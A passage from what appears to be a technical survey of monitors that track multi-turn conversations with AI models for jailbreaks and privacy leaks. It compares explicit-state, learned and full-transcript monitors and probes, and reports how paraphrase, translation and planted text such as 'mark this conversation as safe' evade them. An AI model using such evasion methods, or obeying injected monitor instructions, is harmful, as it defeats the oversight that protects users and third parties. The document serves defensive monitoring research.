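The graph of disclosures is the easiest to check. A reviewer can see that it lists a location for the partner, find the reply that contained it and correct the entry if the program misread the text. They can't check entry 1,407 of DeepContext's vector this way, because there is no correct value to compare it with. An operator can also set "identity checked" to true in an explicit state if the account holder comes to the phone and passes an identity check, but they wouldn't know which numbers to change in a learned vector.

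Robustness to rephrasing is also harder to test with learned vectors. With named facts, a tester can reword a message and check whether the same facts are extracted. But two wordings almost always produce slightly different vectors, and the tester can't tell whether the difference is harmless or means the network failed to record the caller's claim. Comparing the risk scores helps somewhat, but the two wordings can give the same score now and different scores several turns later. Retraining also makes saved states unusable, because the entries of the new network's vector don't correspond to those of the old one.

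Some of this information is recoverable. Dokme and Heck read slots and values from a language model's internal activity, so a similar tool might find "the caller claims verification" in a monitor's vector. Finding that fact there wouldn't prove that the alarm depended on it. Mishra and colleagues suggest tracing each CRA-Net alarm to the inputs that contributed most, which could at least direct a reviewer to a rise in disclosures at a particular turn. Any mistakes in those inputs, including the refusal detector's, would carry over into the explanation.

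Albrethsen and colleagues call DeepContext's hidden state a compact audit trail, but it records only that the numbers changed. They also propose adding state machines with fixed rules to reduce false alarms and give regulators precise explanations, but those rules would again need grounding.

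## The alternative without a state: rereading the whole conversation

A monitor with a compact state discards most of the conversation, including details that may matter later. A monitor can avoid this loss by keeping the full transcript and giving it to a language model or classifier at every turn. Used this way, GPT-4o-mini perfectly separated the harmful and harmless synthetic sessions in CRA-Bench.

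Nobody has to choose the relevant facts in advance. The operator supplies a policy in ordinary language or a set of labelled conversations, and the model identifies the relevant details at each turn. The phone company's policy might allow the assistant to give account details only to callers who have passed an identity check. A model given this policy and the transcript can flag the disclosure in turn 6, even if nobody has defined a proposition for "the caller claims that a colleague verified them". If the account holder had come to the phone in turn 5 and given the right PIN, the model could allow the same disclosure, whereas SpecGuard might still raise an alarm.

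Rereading also lets the monitor reinterpret earlier turns in light of later ones, which SpecGuard never does. This is especially useful against split requests.

### A classifier with two levels

Most language models use attention, in which the network compares tokens (words or pieces of words) with each other. Comparing every token with every other in 24 messages of 256 tokens each takes 6,144², or about 37.7 million, comparisons per layer. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* describes a design from the security company Zscaler that needs fewer comparisons. Its first network encodes each message separately, which takes 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million, comparisons per layer. This network produces one summary vector per message and one vector per token. A second, smaller network compares the summaries with each other and can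 look up individual tokens in any message, which adds about 150,000 comparisons per layer.

The researchers trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, 42 percent of them jailbreaks.

| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical detector | 92.1% | 2.8% | 0.94 |
| Same first network, summaries averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% | 0.84 |
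| Llama 3.3 70B, full conversation, majority of three judgements | 37.0% | 3.2% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, recent messages only (up to four) | 36.2% | 3.4% | 0.51 |

The paper gives Claude Opus 4.7 an F1 of 0.869, but the reported recall and precision imply 0.84, so the detector's lead is larger than the paper states. However, the detector had an advantage because its training data covered the same kinds of attack as the test set and shared several of its sources. The researchers did remove test conversations whose opening or closing messages matched the training data. The result is good evidence that a small trained classifier can beat a much larger general-purpose model on familiar attacks, but weaker evidence that it can do so on new ones.

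Giving a model the full conversation helps little without guidance on what to look for. Llama 3.3 70B did hardly any better with the full conversation than with the last few messages, although the two tests also used different prompts.

The version that averages the summaries is, in effect, a monitor with a compact state, since a program can update the average from its old value and the new message. Its recall is 16.5 points lower. In a 24-message conversation, one suspicious message makes up only one twenty-fourth of the average. A recurrent network can learn a better update, so other compact states may lose less recall.

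Despite its title, the paper mostly tests short conversations. They average 9.3 messages, or fewer than five turns. The detector keeps only the latest 24 messages, about twelve turns, and cuts each one off after 256 tokens. A refusal in turn 4 would drop out of its input at around turn 17, while one stored bit could record the refusal indefinitely. The detector's input also leaves out the assistant's latest reply. In turn 6 of the phone company conversation, the input would include the caller's request to continue but not the address in the draft.

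### Monitors that advise the assistant

Guo and colleagues trained a monitor called TrajSafe to influence the assistant's reply instead of only raising an alarm. They developed it with HarmAmp, the benchmark in which they compared single harmful requests with conversations. HarmAmp has 432 malicious and 446 harmless scenarios, with about four steps each. In a malicious scenario, the user must need more help than a web search would provide and want something usable, such as working code. In 64 percent of these scenarios, the assistant supplies knowledge or skills that the user lacks. In 23 percent, it turns information about a target into something the user can act on.

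TrajSafe is a language model with 3 billion parameters. Before each reply, it reads the user's new message, the earlier conversation and its own earlier advice. It then either does nothing or instructs the assistant, for example, to ask about the user's purpose, leave out certain details or refuse. At turn 5, it might tell the phone company's assistant to ask for a PIN before continuing.

During training, a simulated user pursues a harmless or malicious goal. At each turn, the training program samples several pieces of advice and continues the conversation separately from each one, which reveals their later effects. It scores a finished conversation as

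$$R=\tfrac12(1-h)+\tfrac12 s,$$

where *h* is the harm, from 0 to 1, and *s* scores the number of interventions. For a malicious goal, *s* is 1 if the monitor intervenes once or twice, falls by 0.3 for each further intervention, and is 0 if it never intervenes. For a harmless goal, *s* is 1 without interventions and less than 0.3 with any. A malicious conversation with a harm of 0.1 therefore scores 0.95 after two interventions but only 0.65 after four. If the monitor does nothing and the harm is still only 0.1, the score is 0.45.

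The next table compares TrajSafe with gpt-oss-safeguard, a 20-billion-parameter guard model that also received the full history. "Harm" is the share of malicious conversations with a harmful reply, and "refusals" is the share of harmless conversations in which the assistant refused unnecessarily.

| Assistant | Monitor | Harm | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 86.4% | 8.9% |
| | gpt-oss-safeguard | 29.6% | 55.5% |
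| | TrajSafe | 9.9% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 42.4% | 21.2% |
| | gpt-oss-safeguard | 14.4% | 62.3% |
| | TrajSafe | 0.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 14.4% | 12.3% |
| | gpt-oss-safeguard | 6.1% | 53.4% |
| | TrajSafe | 0.8% | 15.1% |

The guard model read the same conversations but did worse than TrajSafe on both measures, partly because its alarms only triggered a general warning to the assistant, whereas TrajSafe wrote specific advice. TrajSafe had also trained on scenarios from the same benchmark. Its advantage was smaller but still large on AgentHarm, a collection of tasks not used in its training. There, with Llama-3.1-8B, TrajSafe reduced harm from 73.1 to 15.4 percent, compared with 32.7 percent for the guard model.

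False alarms also do less harm when a monitor gives advice than when it blocks. TrajSafe intervened on 12.9 percent of questions when Llama-3.1-8B was tested on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, but accuracy fell only from 68.7 to 68.3 percent.

In *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a similar monitor, STREAM, from 2,177 conversations. People who knew the attacker's goal labelled every turn for malicious intent, choosing from 37 categories and rating severity from 0 to 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote a reason for each label, and the researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the results. When STREAM detects malicious intent, it adds a warning to the user's message before the assistant reads it.

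With GPT-4.1 as the assistant, STREAM reduced the success rate of Crescendo attacks from 88 to 18 percent, of ActorAttack from 62 to 14 percent, and of X-Teaming from 100 to 90 percent. The average across the three fell from 83.3 to 40.7 percent, while the same small model without fine-tuning reduced it only to 79.3 percent. STREAM's training data included ActorAttack conversations, but Kuo and colleagues don't name Crescendo as a source. STREAM can therefore generalise to some other attacks, but the X-Teaming result shows that it doesn't do so reliably. Its warnings also lowered GPT-4.1's MMLU score from 91.3 to 87.2 percent, a much larger loss than TrajSafe caused.

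### What rereading costs

Suppose a conversation has 40 turns of 500 tokens each. A monitor that rereads everything processes 500 tokens at turn 1, 1,000 at turn 2 and 20,000 at turn 40. The total is

$$500\times\frac{40\times41}{2}=410{,}000.$$

In a conversation of 40 turns with 500 tokens each, a monitor that reads only the new turn processes 20,000 tokens in total. If it also reads a 200-token written state at each turn, the total rises to 28,000.

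Storing intermediate results removes most of this difference. In the usual kind of chatbot model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so new messages don't change the results for old ones. The program can save these results and process only the new 500 tokens at each turn. Those tokens still have to attend to the whole conversation, which takes more work as it grows. If N tokens require about N²/2 comparisons per layer, the totals are:

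| Method | Tokens processed | Comparisons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Reread everything | 410,000 | 2.8 billion |
| Reread with stored results | 20,000 | 200 million |
| Read only the new turn | 20,000 | 5 million |

Attention is only part of a model's computation, especially in short conversations, so the actual difference between the last two methods is much smaller than 40 to 1. Memory may be the larger problem. A small model with 28 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in each layer needs about 115 kilobytes per token, or 2.3 gigabytes for the whole conversation. A hundred temporal rules might need 500 bytes. The stored results are also a kind of dialogue state, but they grow with every turn and nobody can read them. If the operator deletes them to free memory while the user is away, the monitor has to process the whole transcript again.

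This method works only if the earlier text stays the same. When a monitor drops the oldest message to stay within a length limit, it generally has to recompute the rest. Classifiers in which earlier tokens also attend to later ones have to reprocess the whole conversation after every message. The hierarchical detector mostly avoids this problem, because a live version could save the encoding of each message and rerun only the small second network.

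In Guo and colleagues' tests on two H200 processors, a turn took 9.6 seconds without a monitor, 12.9 with TrajSafe and 18.3 with gpt-oss-safeguard. The conversations were short, so these figures don't show how the delay grows over 40 turns. TrajSafe also has to write out its reasoning and advice, and storing earlier results doesn't shorten that step. SpecGuard takes about 55 milliseconds per turn on a single process.

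### What developers use

Anthropic developed its exchange classifier, which reads a reply together with the input that led to it, in response to attacks in which one can't be understood without the other. For example, a user can tell the assistant to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" so that the reply looks harmless by itself. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the classifier checks the reply in batches of tokens as the assistant writes it, using the full conversational context.

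A monitor as capable as the assistant can double running costs, according to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic's later design avoids most of this cost by using a probe, a very small classifier that converts a weighted sum of the assistant's internal activations into a probability of harm. The assistant already produces these activations when it reads the conversation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many. The system smooths out brief spikes with a moving average of the probe's score, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

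The probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5 percent of it to a larger classifier, which makes the final decision together with the probe. The table compares this system with earlier versions. High-risk attacks are strategies that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Production queries refused |
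|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings in compute are large and clear. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1 percent added compute for Claude Opus 4.0. Too few attacks succeeded to rank the last three systems by security, since one more success would have doubled the final system's rate. All these tests cover a narrow set of weapons questions, so they are weak evidence of how well such a system would detect a privacy breach or a delusional spiral.

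An explicit state could fill the same role as the probe. In the 40-turn example, a monitor that uses little compute could read every new turn and send 5.5 percent of turns to a second monitor that rereads the whole transcript. The two would process about 43,000 tokens on average, even without stored results. The second monitor would still miss anything the first didn't send it.

With two of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, OpenAI also uses activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. Other systems search across conversations for unsafe patterns that aren't visible at any single moment. In higher-risk cases, OpenAI may pause the answer while a larger reasoning model reviews the conversation. For long-running agents, OpenAI describes a monitor that follows the entire sequence of actions and can pause the session so the user can inspect it.

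Probes may also detect things that the text doesn't reveal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites work in which probes identified deceptive intent, often earlier and more efficiently than text classifiers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports concern at Anthropic that monitors will catch fewer problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, because models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. This is a strong argument for probes when the assistant may be misbehaving. It matters less for the phone company, because any monitor that reads a reply can detect an address in it.

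A probe can also score well for the wrong reason. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that even an AUROC of 0.998 doesn't prove that a monitor has identified malicious content. The monitor may have found some other difference between the two groups, much as a program that counts messages can separate the attacks in CoSafe. The paper also notes that probes can become outdated when the developer updates the model, so an operator has to retest them after each update.

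### Auditing a verdict

When a temporal rule raises an alarm, another program can replay the rule on the stored propositions. Rerunning a language model on the same transcript may reproduce its verdict, but doesn't show which part of the conversation led to it. TrajSafe and STREAM write explanations, but a convincing explanation can still be wrong about what caused the verdict. STREAM learned from reasons Claude wrote to support labels people had already assigned, so its training rewarded plausible justifications.

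A reviewer can still check much of an explanation. If it cites a refusal in turn 4, the reviewer can look for that refusal in the transcript. The reviewer can also remove turn 4 and rerun the monitor to see whether the risk score falls, although the shortened conversation may no longer make sense. A reviewer has to check explicit propositions against the text too, but SpecGuard's witness shows which passages to check.

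Some monitors read a model's activations, and researchers have begun to translate these into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. The reconstructions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations. The descriptions usually had the right theme but sometimes included invented details, such as the name of a particular king when the text mentioned only his dynasty. In the phone company conversation, such a tool might correctly report an attempt to get around an identity check but misidentify who claimed to have done the check. A reviewer could use the report as a lead but would need the transcript for evidence.

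### Long transcripts and hostile text

A longer transcript contains more evidence but also more irrelevant text. In the tests of TRAC, language models that judged the complete record became less accurate as the relevant events moved further apart. HarmAmp's plans have about four steps, and the hierarchical detector discards older messages, so their strong results are weak evidence of how well a monitor would work if it had to connect turn 4 with turn 40. Better models will probably make fewer such mistakes. An operator could also have the model keep notes during the conversation, but those notes would be a dialogue state, with the same risk of omitting something important.

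The monitor also reads text written by the person it is supposed to catch. A caller could write that the security team has reviewed this conversation and that any monitor should mark it as safe. A general-purpose language model might follow this instruction. A classifier that outputs only a score can't follow instructions in the same way, but the sentence could still lower the score. Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may develop methods to evade TrajSafe.

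A language model that extracts facts for an explicit state reads the same hostile text and can make the same mistake. But if it answers a separate question for each fact, one wrong answer may leave the others correct, and the program that applies the rules never reads the caller's words. When one model reads the whole conversation and gives a single verdict, the caller only has to mislead that model.

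## What rephrasing does to an explicit state

An explicit-state monitor applies its rules only to the facts that a grounding step extracts from the user's words, so rewording can change a verdict only by changing those facts. Whether rewording changes them depends on how the grounding step works and how much the wording changes.

### When two wordings get the same verdict

Let γ(H) be the trace that the grounding step produces from a conversation H, and let M(γ(H)) be the verdict on that trace. M is a fixed program, so for a reworded conversation H′

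$$\gamma(H)=\gamma(H')\ \Longrightarrow\ M(\gamma(H))=M(\gamma(H')).$$

Li and colleagues prove that if two traces have the same length and agree on every proposition in a rule, SpecGuard's automaton for that rule passes through the same states on both, even if the traces differ in other facts. The length condition matters in practice because a caller who spreads one message over two turns adds a turn to the trace. A rule that checks for a disclosure on the very next turn can then miss it, even if the grounding step gets every fact right.

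A useful test has to check accuracy as well as consistency, as the paired score for booking trackers does. Otherwise, a grounding step that never finds any facts would pass, because it gives the same answer for every wording, even though it catches nothing.

Testers also have to decide which messages count as equivalent. Kekatos and colleagues report that automated fact-checkers routinely match new claims to ones already checked, but without a stated criterion for when two claims mean the same thing. A monitor can use a weaker criterion than identical meaning, because two messages only have to agree on the facts its rules use. A caller who says they went through all of this with the last person hasn't strictly said that they passed the check. The designer can still decide that this counts as "the caller claims an earlier verification", and record the decision with other borderline examples.

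In a live conversation, rewording a message also changes the assistant's reply, so a test that keeps the reply fixed measures only the grounding step. An attacker's task is harder because the new wording has to get past the monitor and still persuade the assistant to help.

### How errors combine

SpecGuard's first rule requires four facts: a harmful objective, a request for practical steps, substantive content in the reply, and procedural detail. It also requires the absence of a refusal, which this calculation assumes the monitor always detects correctly. If the grounding step finds each fact with probability p, and the errors are independent, it finds all four with probability p⁴, which is 81 percent for p = 0.95 and 41 percent for p = 0.8.

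A conversation can also match another rule. SpecGuard's third rule has the same conditions as the first, except that the reply must enable action or contain targeted content, rather than contain procedural detail. Suppose a conversation truly satisfies both rules, and count "enables action or contains targeted content" as one fact. The rules then share three of their four facts, so the chance of an alarm is p³(1 − (1 − p)²), which is lower than the 1 − (1 − p⁴)² it would be if the rules failed independently.

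| Chance of finding each fact | One rule | Two rules, if independent | Two rules sharing three facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 97% | 86% |
| 90% | 66% | 88% | 72% |
| 80% | 41% | 65% | 49% |

Longer conversations also give the monitor more chances to find a match, but again this helps less than it would if errors were independent. With independent errors, one rule would have a 79 percent chance of matching at least once when the pattern occurs in three turns and p is 0.8. But people tend to keep their way of speaking, and a fixed text pattern misses the same sentence every time. If one caller in five uses phrasing that the monitor never recognises as a harmful objective, a rule that needs this fact can't catch more than 80 percent of callers, however long they talk.

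Requiring several facts also reduces false alarms. If none of the four is true and the monitor wrongly finds each one 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, it finds all four together about six times in a million. The reduction is smaller for harmless conversations about sensitive subjects, because some of the facts are true in them. If three are true, a single error on the fourth causes a false alarm.

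### Fixed patterns or a language model

SpecGuard's fixed text patterns are repeatable and readable, but they cover only phrasings that the developers saw or thought of. Li and colleagues acknowledge that overly restrictive specifications may fit a small set of fixed phrasings and miss realistic variants.

Their paper reports no rewording test. It does report adding forbidden labels such as "the reply is unsafe" to 5,000 random traces, which changed none of the verdicts. This confirms that the program ignores those labels, but not that it finds the same facts when they are worded differently. SpecGuard also scored high on datasets that the developers hadn't used to write the patterns. Those scores are better evidence because the conversations contain varied language, although nobody wrote them to evade SpecGuard.

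A language model can recognise phrasings that no developer listed. It probably interprets "the last person" as an employee and "all of this" as including the identity check. The temporal rule applied to its output is still exact, but the hardest judgement is again made by a neural network whose reasons are hidden.

The choice therefore depends partly on how much a language model's answers change with the wording. The closest measurements are of guard models, which judge whether a text or an action is safe. These models don't extract separate facts, so the results are only indirect evidence about grounding.

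### How guard models react to paraphrase

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. A small language model paraphrased replies and discarded paraphrases that it judged to have a different meaning. Each guard model then rated every version from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with a cut-off of 0.5. A reply counted as a flip if at least one paraphrase landed on the other side of the cut-off from the original.

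| Score of the original reply | Replies with at least one flip, across the six models |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.25, confidently unsafe | 36–75% |
| Between 0.25 and 0.75 | 24–83% |
| 0.75 or more, confidently safe | 0.06–0.80% |

The pattern is worrying because paraphrase often made an unsafe reply look safe, but rarely the reverse. The large figures need some caution because one flip among many paraphrases is enough for a reply to count. With ten paraphrases per reply, a flip rate of only 6.7 percent per paraphrase would produce a figure of 50 percent if the flips were independent. Some paraphrases may also have removed the harm. The model that filtered them had a precision of over 90 percent on a standard similarity test, but if one in ten paraphrases had a different meaning, 65 percent of sets of ten would contain at least one of these.

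Refusals matter especially here because all ten of SpecGuard's rules depend on recognising them. Pinneri and Louizos also wrote and checked sets of 15 to 18 refusals and agreements by hand. In one example, a guard model gave two polite refusals safety scores of 0.98 and 0.41. Guard models judge safety, not whether the assistant refused, but the example suggests that even a simple, common kind of reply can get inconsistent readings.

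*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) found much smaller effects. The researchers tested 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe. Each guard read the user's request, what the agent had done so far and the proposed action. The researchers reworded 58 requests in six ways in English, including typing errors and a human paraphrase, and kept everything else in the 1,220 test steps the same.

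They also measured how often verdicts changed when only the spacing of the request changed. This is a useful control because a guard's answer can change for reasons unrelated to wording. Verdicts changed in 1.7 percent of cases for Claude Sonnet 5 and 12.7 percent for gpt-oss-120b, even with randomness in the models' output set to its minimum. A monitor that used gpt-oss-120b for grounding might therefore be hard to audit, because a second run could produce a different trace.

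With this noise subtracted, English rewording changed the verdicts of general-purpose guards by at most 1.4 percentage points. The verdicts of AgentDoG and ShieldAgent, two guards built for agents, changed by 1.8 and 3.5 points. Rewording significantly lowered recall only for gpt-oss-120b, by 1.3 points.

Translation had a larger effect. For the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average change was 1.5 points in French and 4.4 in Amharic, and one guard lost 7.4 points of recall in Amharic. The effect was also uneven. One guard blocked 12 percent of the steps related to a request before it was translated into Turkish, and 92 percent afterward. SpecGuard has only English and Chinese patterns, so it would probably find very few facts in a Turkish conversation.

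Several things probably explain the difference between the two studies. Demirkiran and Ernstberger report averages instead of counting any flip in a set, and many of their models are newer. They also reworded only the request, so the guards could still read the unchanged action. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate guard, gave identical verdicts on the original steps with and without the request, so the request's wording could hardly have affected them. A chat monitor often has no evidence separate from the wording, because the messages and replies are what it has to judge. Pinneri and Louizos' test is closer to that situation, though its models are older and smaller.

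Text around the message can matter too. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports that adding even one harmless, irrelevant document to the context changed some of the verdicts from five guardrails. A language model that extracts facts from turn 40 may need earlier turns to understand what a phrase like "all of this" refers to, but those turns can distract it.

Guard models can be much more sensitive to new requests than to paraphrases. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on public test prompts and 145 newly written ones. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0 percent on the public prompts to 33.8 percent on the new ones, while that of Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points. The new prompts weren't paraphrases of the public ones, so part of the gap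 may come from harder content. Some models may also have seen the public prompts in training. Either way, a good score on familiar prompts is weak evidence of how well a grounding model will handle an attacker's own words.

### A benchmark with more varied wording

Mishra and colleagues tested how much the repeated sentences in CRA-Bench had helped the monitors. They had GPT-4o-mini write eight paraphrases of each of the benchmark's 75 templates, then regenerated the sessions. The number of different user messages nearly tripled to 3,359, and none appeared more than 36 times. Session length, types of harm and the pace of escalation stayed the same.

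The next table compares the two versions by AUROC and by false positive rate (FPR) at a threshold chosen for 90 percent recall. CRA-Net DA is a variant of the recurrent network CRA-Net that is penalized during training if a second network can predict the type of harm in a session from CRA-Net DA's memory. This should make it less likely to learn clues that only work for one type.

| Monitor | AUROC, original | AUROC, paraphrased | FPR, original | FPR, paraphrased |
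|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of designed scores | 0.598 | 0.569 | 66.7% | 72.5% |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.829 | 0.8% | 42.5% |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.919 | 0.919 | 29.2% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, full transcript | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% | 0% |

CRA-Net fell from an almost perfect score to a false positive rate of 42.5 percent, which suggests that it had relied heavily on repeated text. On split requests, its AUROC dropped from 0.959 to 0.417, worse than guessing. Paraphrasing changes the designed scores that the network receives, so a state made of named numbers can still depend on wording.

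Mishra and colleagues retrained the networks on the paraphrased sessions, so the test doesn't measure invariance in the strict sense. A strict test would train a monitor once and compare its scores on the original and reworded versions of the same session. Some of the change may also come from the training itself. A version of CRA-Net without the penalty that discourages it from tracking session length improved from 0.881 to 0.931.

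CRA-Net DA's overall score was the same with and without paraphrasing, but its scores on each type of harm changed. Its AUROC rose from 0.534 to 0.735 on split requests and fell slightly, from 1.000 to 0.979, on accumulated disclosures. Mishra and colleagues describe its representation as paraphrase-invariant, but equal averages on two sets of sessions don't establish that. GPT-4o-mini had a perfect score, but it also wrote the paraphrases, and its own phrasing may be easy for it to interpret.

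Mishra and colleagues describe another test, which modifies harmful sessions by adding harmless turns, paraphrasing, or changing how names appear in the assistant's replies. It would measure how much each change lowers the risk score and delays the alarm. This would be closer to the strict test, but the paper includes no results for it.

### New kinds of attack and human writers

An attacker can change the structure of an attack as well as its words. Mishra and colleagues added two types of harm to the paraphrased benchmark. In one, the user gets the assistant to play a character before making the harmful request. In the other, the user surrounds the request with long, unrelated material. They then trained CRA-Net on four of the five types and tested it on the remaining one.

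| Type left out of training | AUROC with two training types | AUROC with four training types |
|---|---|---|
| Split requests | 0.161 | 0.339 |
| Escalation | 0.914 | 1.000 |
| Accumulated disclosures | 0.076 | 0.418 |
| Character play | not tested | 0.745 |
| Unrelated material | not tested | 0.636 |

The average rises from 0.384 to 0.628, but the second figure includes two new types that were easier than split requests and accumulated disclosures. With four training types, the average on the three types in both tests is 0.586. More varied training clearly helps, but the network still ranks most of the harmful sessions of two types below harmless ones. CRA-Net DA does about as well overall, with an average of 0.647. An explicit rule can also miss a new attack pattern, even if the grounding step interprets every sentence correctly.

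Mishra and colleagues trained the networks only on the paraphrased synthetic sessions, then tested them on natural language, using 750 gradual attacks written by people and 222 harmless conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats. Every conversation had three user messages, so the number of messages could not distinguish attacks from harmless conversations.

| Monitor | AUROC on human-written attacks |
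|---|---|
| Weighted sum of designed scores | 0.063 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.695 |
| CRA-Net | 0.919 |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.929 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.997 |

Llama Guard 3 had scored 0.996 on the synthetic benchmark with five types of harm, so success on synthetic conversations didn't guarantee success on human ones. CRA-Net transferred surprisingly well, considering how poorly it handled new types of attack. One reason may be that the human attacks were all gradual escalations, the type it had handled best before. Another may be that the attacks and the harmless chats came from different collections, so a monitor could partly separate them by differences in subject or style unrelated to harm.

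AUROC also doesn't show how poorly the alarm threshold transferred to human conversations. With the threshold from the synthetic sessions, CRA-Net caught only 20.7 percent of the human-written attacks, with a false positive rate of 1.8 percent. It still ranked conversations well, but it scored the human ones much lower than the synthetic ones. A threshold low enough to catch 90 percent of the attacks would have raised the false positive rate to 16.2 percent. An operator can't choose such a threshold without labelled conversations from the service's own users.

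The guard models' thresholds are harder to assess. The paper lists a false positive rate of 100 percent for Qwen3Guard at 90 percent recall. That would limit its AUROC to at most 0.95, which contradicts the reported 0.997.

These results favour text-reading models over the designed scores that Mishra and colleagues used. They don't show whether explicit state is fragile in general, because the designed scores depended on a weak refusal detector and an unreliable name-finding program. A stronger grounding model could supply better facts to the same kind of state.

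### Between fixed patterns and an opaque verdict

A developer can ask a language model narrow questions instead of asking whether the whole conversation is safe. For the phone company, these might include "Does the caller claim that someone has already verified them?" and "Does the reply contain an address?" Each answer still comes from an opaque model, but a person can check it against the text without deciding whether the conversation is harmful. The developer can also measure accuracy on each question separately and replace the model only where it does badly. Asking narrow questions takes more computation, since a list of 15 facts could mean 15 questions per turn unless the model answers several at once.

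Errors still compound when the questions are narrow. If a model changes 2 percent of its answers between runs, and the changes are independent, at least one of four answers will change in about 8 percent of cases. Saving the answers at least lets a later audit use the same trace as the live monitor.

Assigning probabilities to facts, as in PL-Guard, can reduce the effect of vague wording. Suppose a rule requires four independent facts, each with a probability of 0.9. If vaguer wording lowers one probability to 0.4, the probability that all four hold falls from 66 to 29 percent, which might still justify a closer look.

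This only helps if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that facts rated at 40 percent are true about 40 percent of the time. Calibration appears to be related to consistency across paraphrases. Pinneri and Louizos trained guard models to give paraphrases similar scores, and this reduced calibration error by up to 40 percent, although they hadn't trained for it. Standard calibration methods also made the scores vary less across paraphrases.

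Their training method uses agreement between rewordings directly. For every set of paraphrases, a program computes one target score p̂. Training then reduces the average distance between the individual scores pᵢ and the target:

$$\mathcal L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert p_i-\hat p\rvert.$$

The method needs no human labels, but its results depend on the training target. Suppose five versions of an unsafe reply receive safety scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.53, so training towards the mean would teach the model to call all five safe, which is consistent but wrong. In the experiments, using the mean raised scores and lowered accuracy on a separate safety test. Using the median also lowered accuracy.

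Pinneri and Louizos therefore check whether a few scores lie far from the rest. The target is the 25th percentile (0.3 in the example) if a few versions look much safer than the others, the 75th if a few look much less safe, and the 40th if the scores are roughly symmetric. This reduced the average flip rate from 44.5 to 24.7 percent for the larger Llama Guard 3 and from 27.9 to 9.1 percent for the larger Granite Guardian. Accuracy on the separate test rose by about two points for both.

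The gains carried over only partly to four writing styles not used in training. The flip rate among replies that Llama Guard rated confidently unsafe fell from 58.3 to 37.0 percent, but the rate among those it rated confidently safe rose from 6.5 to 10.0 percent. For Granite Guardian, the rate among confidently safe replies rose from 18.9 to 26.9 percent. Pinneri and Louizos conclude that the improvement generalises, but for these two models it does so mainly for replies rated unsafe.

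A monitor can also compare rewordings while it runs by paraphrasing the caller's message, asking the same question about five versions, and taking the majority answer. If each answer is right 80 percent of the time and errors are independent, the majority is right 94 percent of the time, and the chance of finding all four facts rises from 41 to 79 percent. Real errors will overlap, because the same model makes similar mistakes on similar sentences. The paraphrasing model can also make the caller's claim clearer or remove it. Accepting a fact if any of the five answers is yes would catch more claims, but it would raise a false positive rate of 5 percent per answer to 23 percent.

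The remaining option is to let the grounding step return "unknown". In three-valued logic, "true and unknown" is unknown, while "false and unknown" is false. A rule that needs four facts is therefore unknown only if at least one fact is unknown and none is false. This limits how many conversations need a second check by a larger model or a person. "Unknown" differs from the "undecided" verdict in runtime verification, where the facts so far are certain but later turns could change the outcome.

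The phone company can choose a safe default for each unknown fact. If the monitor can't determine whether the assistant has verified the caller, it should treat the caller as unverified and request another check. If it can't determine whether a draft contains the partner's address, it should hold the draft. These defaults inconvenience some honest callers. They also don't help when unfamiliar wording produces a confident but wrong "no", and attackers will look for such wording.

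### What robustness estimates and certificates guarantee

Testing a few paraphrases gives examples of success or failure, but researchers have also developed more systematic guarantees. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2026) studies RoMA, a method that estimates how often small random changes to an input would change a model's answer, and proposes using it to monitor language models while they run.

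In *Towards Robust LLMs* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, they distinguish two definitions. Let N(x) be the answer that a network gives for input x, and let x₀ be the original input. The network is locally robust if

$$N(x)=N(x_0)\quad\text{for every }x\text{ with }\lVert x-x_0\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

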